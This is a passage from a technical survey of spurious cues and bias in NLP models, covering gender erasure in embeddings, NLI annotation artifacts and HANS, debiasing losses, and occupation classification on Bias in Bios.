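LEOPARD hid gender from a non-linear classifier while keeping most of the agreement with human judgements. It reduced that agreement much more than linear erasure had, where removing one dimension lowered it only from 0.399 to 0.392 on a different set of word pairs. The result covers only the classifiers that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained, so a stronger one might still detect gender.

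Work from 2026 tries to supply the missing guarantee. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns the original vector $x$ into an erased vector $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ together with the attribute $c$. The training loss adds the rebuilding error to a penalty for any statistical dependence between $z$ and $c$:

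$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{HSIC}(Z, C)$$

In this formula, $e$ is the encoder, $d$ is the decoder and HSIC is a measure of dependence that, with a suitable similarity function, equals zero only when $Z$ and $C$ are independent. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder does not need to store it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the erased vector contains no information about the attribute and keeps as much of the other information as any such vector can. They also report a better balance between erasure and usefulness than Obliviator, another method from 2026, which penalises non-linear dependence directly.

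The proof describes the ideal outcome and does not guarantee that training will reach it. It also assumes that everything worth keeping in a vector is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues concede that otherwise no method can fully erase the attribute and keep everything else, though small departures from independence did little harm in their simulations. For stereotyped words, the departure may not be small. If the texts about hospitals and childcare are also the texts about women, then the meaning of "nurse" gives some information about gender, and removing all of that information also removes part of the meaning.

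### Vectors without a task

None of these experiments on static vectors involves a decision about a person. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, and Gonen and Goldberg's CV screener is also hypothetical. Word vectors alone have no true labels for people and make no predictions about them, so they have no true-positive-rate gap or worst-group accuracy. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that embeddings reproduce findings from psychology. Other researchers later treated it as a predictor of bias in applications, a step that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Testing whether WEAT predicts such bias, or whether erasing gender from the vectors changes anyone's chance of a correct decision,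 requires a system that performs a task and a record of its errors.

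## Spurious cues in natural language inference

Unlike word vectors, natural language inference (NLI) has true labels and a record of errors, and its best-known shortcuts have little social content. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. The task appealed to researchers because a right answer seemed to require understanding both sentences.

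Most of the training data came from two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. For SNLI, crowdworkers read captions of Flickr photographs and wrote one hypothesis for each label, producing around 570,000 pairs. MultiNLI was built the same way and has around 430,000 pairs, with premises from more varied sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had relied on a few habits to write quickly. One SNLI premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", for which the hypotheses were:

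| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

The instructions may have encouraged this. The example in the SNLI guidelines paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailment. For contradictions, workers often described the people in the picture as sleeping or wrote about a cat, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

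### Labels from half the input

These habits allow a program to guess the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and between 52% and 54% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% on SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on hypotheses alone, and it reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

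To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ occurs with each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would appear with each about a third of the time. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) report in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs in the SNLI training set, so 99.5% of the pairs containing it are contradictions.

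Some cues were broader than a single word. In a dataset of automatic paraphrases, the non-entailed hypotheses were often ungrammatical, and the network seemed to have learned to recognise bad grammar. In another dataset, some hypotheses, such as "The campaign was sentient", were false whatever the premise. Poliak and colleagues put this case in a different category, because a system that uses the fact that campaigns have no feelings is relying on world knowledge rather than an accident of the data.

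To test whether stronger systems also guess from the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it did not. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. The gap is suggestive, but pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

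### The HANS challenge set

A challenge set provides a more direct test because its designers choose the cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models labelled a pair as entailment whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those pairs correctly by learning a separate shortcut about negation while keeping the one about shared words.

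McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. In half of the examples the shortcut gives the right answer, and in half it gives the wrong one. They covered three versions of the shortcut and tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT:

| Shortcut: accept a hypothesis if it is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
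|---|---|---|---|
| made of words in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right label. The other three models did even worse than BERT on most of the non-entailed pairs.

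The sentences were somewhat hard for people too. Crowdworkers labeled 76% of the pairs correctly, but they were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the shortcut. Three linguists scored 97%.

McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MultiNLI did little to make the model use it. BERT got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet they cite an earlier study in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

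### Changing the training data

If models learn the shortcut from their training data, the obvious remedy is better data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS and barely changed on MultiNLI (from 84.1% to 84.4%).

They then left some sentence types out of the added data to test whether BERT had learned anything more general. On one withheld type, sentences with relative clauses such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 18% to 84%. With passives, however, BERT apparently replaced its shortcut based on shared words with one based on the passive construction. When the added data included only passive premises that entailed their hypotheses, BERT got every non-entailed passive wrong, and when the data included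 only the non-entailed kind, it got every entailed one wrong.

Deleting the easy examples carries a similar risk. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral pairs and becomes a cue for those labels. Many easy examples are also worth keeping because they teach a model true things, such as that a dog is an animal.

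Serrano and colleagues tried to make each of 3,866 words in SNLI occur equally often with all three labels by weighting the examples, without removing any. The words' average departure from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040. Models trained on the weighted data were still significantly more accurate on examples where a word had its usual label than on those where it had an unusual one. The weighting also made pairs of adjacent words more predictive, raising their average departure from the overall label frequencies from 0.059 to 0.122. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models relearned the old cues through these word pairs.

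### Training against a weak model

Other remedies change the training loss rather than the data. A researcher first trains a deliberately weak model, called a bias-only model, that can learn little except the shortcut. It might see only the hypothesis, or only the number of words that the premise and hypothesis share. The researcher then uses the weak model's predictions to adjust how the main model is trained, so that repeating those predictions does little to reduce the loss. At test time, the researcher discards the weak model.

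In the standard loss, cross-entropy, an example costs $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. In Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, the simplest method is a product of experts. It multiplies the main model's probabilities $p$ by the weak model's probabilities $b$, rescales the result to sum to one, and applies cross-entropy to that:

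$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the cue and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the input. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is fixed, then

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

When the labels are equally common, $p(c)$ drops out and the weak model supplies the fraction. The main model therefore learns the other factor, the prediction from everything except the cue.

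Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), keeps the main model's own prediction but shrinks the loss on examples that the weak model gets right:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - b_{y_i})^{\gamma} \log p_{y_i}$$

When $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values reduce the weight of easy examples more sharply, and the usual setting is 2. *BLIND* (2022) later adapted this loss to social bias.

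In an invented example, two training pairs share the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise of pair A is "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis. The premise of pair B is "The actor was paid by the judge", and the correct label is neutral. A weak model that uses only word overlap assigns both pairs a probability of 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 for each other label. Suppose that the main model, early in training, also assigns both pairs the same probabilities, 0.6 for entailment and 0.2 for each other label.

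| Loss | Pair A (entailment) | Pair B (neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Product of experts | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.005 | 1.45 |

For pair A, the product of the two models gives entailment a probability of 0.96, because $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ and the other two products are 0.01 each before normalization. In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's entailment score would have size $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, but here it has size $1 - 0.96 = 0.04$. Pair B, which the shortcut gets wrong, therefore dominates the training.

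The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding artificial tokens to MultiNLI. A token at the start of each hypothesis usually indicated the label, and a second token at the end indicated whether the first was reliable. The weak model received only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model trained with a product of experts overcorrected, giving the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

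This follows from the formula. Let $p^*$ be the best prediction for a pair given everything in the input. The product matches $p^*$ only if the main model's output is proportional to $p^*/b$. If $p^*$ is a third for each label and $b$ is 0.9 for the cue's label and 0.05 for each of the others, the main model has to give the cue's label a probability of 2.7% to cancel the weak model's error. The weak model is not used at test time, so the main model then gives the cue's label too little probability.

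Their second method, learned-mixin, lets the model decide for each example how much weight the weak model should have:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a non-negative number that the model computes from the input. At 1 it gives the product of experts and at 0 it gives ordinary training. With $g = 0.5$, the losses in the invented example would be 0.15 for pair A and 2.69 for pair B. In the artificial data, the model learned to set $g$ to 0 for unreliable cues and to about 1.9 for the rest, and the overcorrection disappeared. On real data, however, it sometimes set $g$ to 0 everywhere and absorbed the shortcut as before. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that is lowest when the weak model's contribution is decisive:

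$$R = w\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. They had to choose $w$ using the test set, so the results for this version are probably somewhat optimistic.

These methods tend to lower accuracy on ordinary test data, because they discount examples that make up most of it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to avoid this. It starts with a teacher, a model of the same kind as the main one with ordinary training. The method makes the teacher's predictions less confident wherever the weak model is confident and right, and trains the main model to match the resulting probabilities $s$:

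$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} s_j \log p_j$$

If the teacher gives pair A a 0.95 probability of entailment, the main model's target for that label might fall to 0.5. The main model still learns that entailment is the most likely label, but training keeps it from assigning entailment a probability near 1. Utama and colleagues' method improved accuracy on HANS by seven percentage points without reducing accuracy on ordinary data.

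### Robust models that encode the cue more strongly

All of these methods are evaluated by a model's answers. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) also examines the model's representations. If a model no longer relies on shared words, one might expect its vectors to contain less information about them.

They trained BERT models on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence, with ordinary training and with several of the remedies. Some of the weak models received only hand-chosen features. Others were ordinary models with a handicap, either a small size (TinyBERT) or a small training set. Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to answer three yes-or-no questions about a pair from its vector:

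- **Overlap:** does the premise contain every word of the hypothesis?
- **Subsequence:** is the hypothesis a subsequence of the premise?
- **Negative words:** does the hypothesis contain one of 27 words such as "no", "never" and "isn't"?

They balanced the probing data so that half of the answers were yes. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how accessible the information is, since a probe may reach the same score easily or only after a great deal of training. They therefore used a measure called minimum description length. Imagine sending the yes-or-no answers to someone who already has the vectors. The sender transmits a first batch at one bit per answer, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then shorten the code for the next batch, and the process repeats. If a probe learns quickly and makes confident, correct predictions, the whole message is short. Compression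 compares the length of this message with the length of one that makes no use of the vectors:

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = |D| \log_2 K$$

$|D|$ is the number of examples and $K$ is the number of possible answers, here two. A compression of 3.2 means that each answer takes about 0.31 bits to encode on average, and a compression of 4.9 means about 0.20 bits.

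The results for overlap on MultiNLI, averaged over five training runs, include these:

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
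| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained alongside | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Every remedy improved the answers but also made the cue easier to read from the vectors. For the subsequence cue, the best model's accuracy on HANS rose from 6.5% to 57.6%, while compression, a measure of how easily the cue can be read, rose from 3.2 to 4.7. The scores vary considerably between runs. For instance, the ordinary model's 38.9% has a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

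Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the gain in robustness with compression across models, for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.289 to 0.757. But each rests on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A better test varied only $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss, where a higher value discounts easy examples more strongly. Compression rose for both overlap and subsequence as they raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

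Greater robustness does not always come with a more decodable cue. The only negative correlation, −0.257, was for negative words on MultiNLI, where some models encoded the cue more strongly without becoming more accurate on hard examples. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of debiased focal loss lowered the compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1 respectively, but both still did better on HANS than ordinary training.

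Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and the number of the subject. The remedies hardly changed the scores on these probes, so the increase was largely specific to the cues and not a sign of richer vectors overall.

### Representing a cue in order to discount it

To handle pair B correctly, a model has to treat complete word overlap as a reason to check who paid whom. This may require a more precise measure of overlap than accepting all such pairs does, which could explain the result. A product of experts adds a further reason, because the main model can cancel the weak model's error only if it can work out what the weak model will predict. Cancelling cannot be the whole explanation, since debiased focal loss does not involve it and produced the highest compression. Nobody has shown directly that the models use the extra information to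 discount the cue.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, showed that a remedy can lower decodability by working on the vectors themselves. Their method adds a second loss that pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart:

1. Train a weak model and collect the training examples on which it is confident but wrong. These contain the cue with an unusual label.
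2. For each training example, pick the examples from this collection that have the same label but are least similar to it, and pull their vectors towards its own.
3. Find examples with a different label that the weak model represents most similarly, and push their vectors away.

Sharing a cue therefore no longer brings two vectors together. On MultiNLI, compression for overlap fell from 3.29 with ordinary training to 2.79, while a product of experts raised it to 3.68 and confidence regularisation to 4.34. Compression for negative words fell from 2.44 to 1.88. Lyu and colleagues also report better accuracy than earlier methods on challenge sets, with no loss on ordinary data. However, a probe could still detect overlap with 85.4% accuracy, down from 88.8%.

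Erasing such a cue completely can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *UNMASK* reports an experiment that used LEACE to remove the directions linked to about ten known NLI cues from BERT. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. Clark and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that fairness researchers often try to remove information about gender or ethnicity from a model, but that the features behind NLI shortcuts are essential to the task. Without information about which words two sentences share, for example, a model will have difficulty comparing them.

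### Cues in newer models

The models in these experiments are small by present standards, and they learned their cues from particular training sets. Large language models learn from far more varied text, but the examples that teach them to follow requests (instruction data) often repeat a limited number of sentence patterns. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, examined whether models associate such a pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech, with a subject area. In their main example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but no meaning.

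They tested this by training OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then presented the same facts in another type's pattern. Every pattern stated only that two names were connected, so the wording did not indicate the type of fact.

| Size of OLMo-2 | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Usual pattern, random words |
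|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

The larger models relied on the pattern no less than the smaller ones, and reversing the meaning of the key words made almost no difference. Random words lowered accuracy sharply, however, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

Evidence about models in ordinary use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, GPT-4o and Llama 4 on tasks from a public instruction dataset. When they replaced words in the instructions for a sentiment task with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with patterns classed as familiar and 36% with others. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so part of the gap comes from how they sorted the patterns. They describe the results for GPT-4o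 and Llama 4 as speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on this dataset. They did not test models that reason at length before answering.

The automatic search in *UNMASK* can also find cues that nobody has thought of. A language model proposes cues and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. After statistical tests confirm that a cue predicts a label, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops, the classifier was relying on something that the edit removed. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the label. One edit may remove several cues, so the drop can overstate the influence of any one of them.

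On MultiNLI, the method rediscovered word overlap and negation without any hints. Of the ten cues it selected, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a successor with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither model used one of the most predictive cues, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not prove that a model depends on it. RoBERTa was also much more robust after ordinary training, scoring 74.5% on the whole of HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT. A version of the product of experts raised BERT's score by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1.

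The same search also found cues in RewardBench2, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Researchers use it to test reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. Most of the cues concerned the form of an answer, such as its length, list items and formatting marks, so a search for individual suspicious words would have missed them. This part of the work examined only the data, not whether any reward model relies on the cues.

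## Predicting occupation from biographies

Gender can act as a spurious cue, much like word overlap or negation. Fairness researchers use Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, to compare how well a classifier recognises the occupations of women and men. Robustness researchers use it to check whether a classifier still works when gender stops predicting occupation.

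De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept 28 frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. The number per occupation ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The job title in the first sentence is the label, which the classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. The researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns, so the dataset has only two genders.

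Besides the logistic regression on averaged embeddings, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two other classifiers: a logistic regression that received a list of the words in each biography, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order.

### Existing imbalances and the true-positive-rate gap

All three classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The classifier based on word lists recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points for women. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons it recognised, women's share would shrink. With $\pi$ for the original share of women, Bayes' rule gives their share among the people correctly labelled:

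$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_{f}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_{f} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TPR}_{m}} = \frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} = 0.116$$

A second round of selection at the same rates would reduce the share from 11.6% to 9.2%. In simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap widened as the imbalance grew, which increased the imbalance further. They argue that where past discrimination caused an imbalance, such a classifier compounds the injustice.

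To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, they removed first names from the test biographies, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and checked whether the predicted occupation changed. In a separate experiment, they deleted the names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training, a step they call scrubbing.

| Input to the classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation of gap with share of women | The same correlation after scrubbing |
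|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The swap shows that gender words affect some predictions directly. Of the female rappers whom the word-list classifier classified correctly only after the swap, 14.7% had previously been classified as models. Scrubbing these words reduced the gender gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but the remaining gaps still followed the existing gender imbalances in the occupations.

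Scrubbed biographies still contain information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not predict gender, and trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with word lists and 68.2% with a recurrent network, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The network trained to predict occupation also gave "women" more weight after scrubbing, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

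However, some of these words may be legitimate evidence of occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. If more female than male surgeons treat breast cancer, for example, then "women" in a surgeon's biography partly describes the work. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would also remove this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered such deletion infeasible because they found so many correlated words.

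### Erasing gender from the vectors

Concept erasure removes gender from a biography's vector instead of its text. *LEACE* reports a test with vectors from BERT and a logistic regression that predicts occupation from them. It summarises the gaps across the set of occupations $C$ by their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y}^2}$$

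Erasure cut this figure from 0.198 to 0.084 and weakened the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors raised the figure to 0.158, about two thirds of the way back, while accuracy rose only to 78.1%. Much of the improvement therefore depended on not refitting the classifier.

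Linear erasure can leave a true-positive-rate gap because it equalises the average vectors of all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women in the same occupation. In an invented dataset with equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, and everyone else is a nurse. Each vector has one coordinate for occupation (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and one for gender (1 for men, −1 for women). The average occupation coordinate is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. LEACE removes this difference by subtracting 0.6 from every man's occupation coordinate and adding 0.6 to every woman's. It also sets the gender coordinate to zero.

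| Group | Occupation coordinate before | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female surgeons | 1 | 1.6 |
| Male nurses | −1 | −1.6 |
| Female nurses | −1 | −0.4 |

Both genders now average zero, so a linear classifier cannot predict gender. But male and female surgeons, who had the same value before, now differ by 1.2. If the coordinates were noisy, a classifier with its cut-off at zero would recognise female surgeons more reliably than male ones. In the real biographies, male surgeons were originally recognised more reliably, so such a shift could narrow the gap, but the method does not ensure that the shift cancels it.

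The guarantee of linear erasure is closer to demographic parity, which ignores people's true occupations. A low score on this kind of measure can be misleading, because an inaccurate model can also get one. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 open language models chose among the 28 occupations without training on the task. It measured unfairness as the distance between the distributions of predicted occupations for men and for women. A SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a distance of 13.3%, compared with 28.3% for a small Qwen2.5 model. But the SmolLM2 model was right only 28.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the Qwen2.5 model and 30.0% for always answering "professor".

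Non-linear erasure removes more gender information but also reduces accuracy more. Saillenfest (2026) compared a new method, MUtE, with FaRM and KRaM, the two neural-network methods that LEOPARD was also tested against. MUtE predicts gender from the vector, then applies one of two series of transformations, depending on the prediction, to give the vectors of men and women nearly the same distribution. The occupation classifiers were small neural networks.

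| BERT vectors | Accuracy on occupation | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 0.164 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 |

Even MUtE lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy. Some loss is unavoidable because a person's occupation is itself evidence of gender, as is the meaning of "nurse" in the word vectors.

### Treating gender as a shortcut

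Orgad and Belinkov, who introduced *BLIND*, regard social bias as a special case of shortcut learning. If a model relies on gender to predict occupation, they reason, its successes and failures should themselves be easy to predict. Their method therefore looks for examples on which the model's success is predictable and gives them less weight in training. It needs no information about anyone's gender:

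1. The main model, such as BERT with a linear classifier on top, computes a vector for a biography and predicts the occupation.
2. A second classifier, the success detector, receives the same vector and predicts whether the main model's answer is right. It never sees the occupation label.
3. The training program compares the detector's prediction with what happened and lowers the weight of the example if the detector was confidently correct.
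4. Both classifiers learn from the result, but the detector's loss does not change the main model's vectors.

The loss is debiased focal loss, but it uses the detector's probability for the actual outcome (success or failure) instead of the weak model's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if this probability is 0.9 and 0.25 if it is 0.5. When gender labels are available, a variant replaces the success detector with a gender detector, which gives less weight to biographies with obvious signs of gender.

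Orgad and Belinkov compared both versions with scrubbing and with two linear erasure methods, INLP and R-LACE. These are the results with BERT, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Needs to know gender | Accuracy | Root-mean-square gap | Correlation of gap with share of women | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 86.4% | 0.136 | 0.809 | 1.559 |
| INLP | Yes | 85.3% | 0.131 | 0.782 | 1.216 |
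| R-LACE | Yes | 86.6% | 0.131 | 0.809 | 1.413 |
| Scrubbing | Yes | 86.3% | 0.123 | 0.704 | 0.901 |
| Gender detector | Yes | 83.4% | 0.122 | 0.602 | 0.709 |
| Gender detector and scrubbing | Yes | 83.0% | 0.111 | 0.569 | 0.584 |
| BLIND | No | 82.6% | 0.137 | 0.694 | 1.097 |

The sufficiency score measures how much a person's gender still reveals about their true occupation once the predicted occupation is known. It is one of several criteria for whether a prediction is equally trustworthy for each group, and lower scores are better.

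BLIND left the size of the gaps unchanged, but it made them follow existing imbalances less closely and improved the sufficiency score. Whether it reduced bias depends on the measure. Scrubbing did better on both the gap and the sufficiency score and barely reduced accuracy, but it works only when a developer already suspects gender bias and can list the words to delete. With DeBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, BLIND lowered the correlation between the gaps and existing imbalances from 0.819 to 0.638, but the drop in the gap from 0.134 to 0.123 was not statistically significant.

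INLP and R-LACE achieved much less here than erasure did in the *LEACE* experiment. Orgad and Belinkov note that, unlike earlier papers, they used test data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. That should not greatly affect true-positive rates, which are already calculated separately for each gender within each occupation. Another possible reason is that they fine-tuned BERT on the occupations, whereas *LEACE* used BERT's vectors without this fine-tuning.

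Orgad and Belinkov ran the same comparison on sentiment in tweets, with race as the protected attribute and dialect (African-American or mainstream American English) as a proxy for it. Erasure worked better on this task. With BERT, R-LACE reduced the gap from 0.267 to 0.142, though accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.5%. The version of their own method with a race detector reduced the gap to 0.124, with an accuracy of 76.2%. BLIND reduced it only to 0.240, and Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with more weight on its earlier mistakes, reduced it to 0.194. But Just Train Twice used race labels to choose its settings, and on the biographies it left the gap with BERT at 0.136.

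The success detector may not learn much about social cues. It was right 85% of the time on occupations and 76% on sentiment, but the main models were right on about 83% and 76% of the test examples, so a detector that always predicted success might do nearly as well. In practice, BLIND mostly reduces the weight of examples that the model has already learned. The choice of examples does seem to matter, since a control version whose detector was trained on random labels brought no significant improvement. But some examples are easy because they contain good evidence, such as the word "surgery" in a surgeon's biography, and reducing their weight may explain part of the lost accuracy.

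Another approach from research on shortcuts is invariant risk minimisation, which uses two or more training sets in which a cue has different strengths. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^{e}(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^{e}(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^{2} \right]$$

$R^e$ is the average loss on training set $e$, $\Phi$ gives the model's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ is fixed at 1, and the gradient shows whether making all the scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss on that set. Suppose a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in one set and 70% in the other. A model that relies on the cue with 80% confidence is not confident enough on the first set and too confident on the second, so it is penalized on both. Relying on a feature that is equally reliable in both sets is not penalized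 in this way.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, first tested this method with artificial cues in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. When they reversed the cue at test time, the method was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, but on data like the training set it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. They also applied it to Bias in Bios, with the link between gender and occupation reversed at test time, and report that it reduced reliance on this more realistic shortcut. The method needs training sets in which the link between gender and occupation differs, but it does not need a gender label for each person.

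### Repairing a classifier without counterexamples

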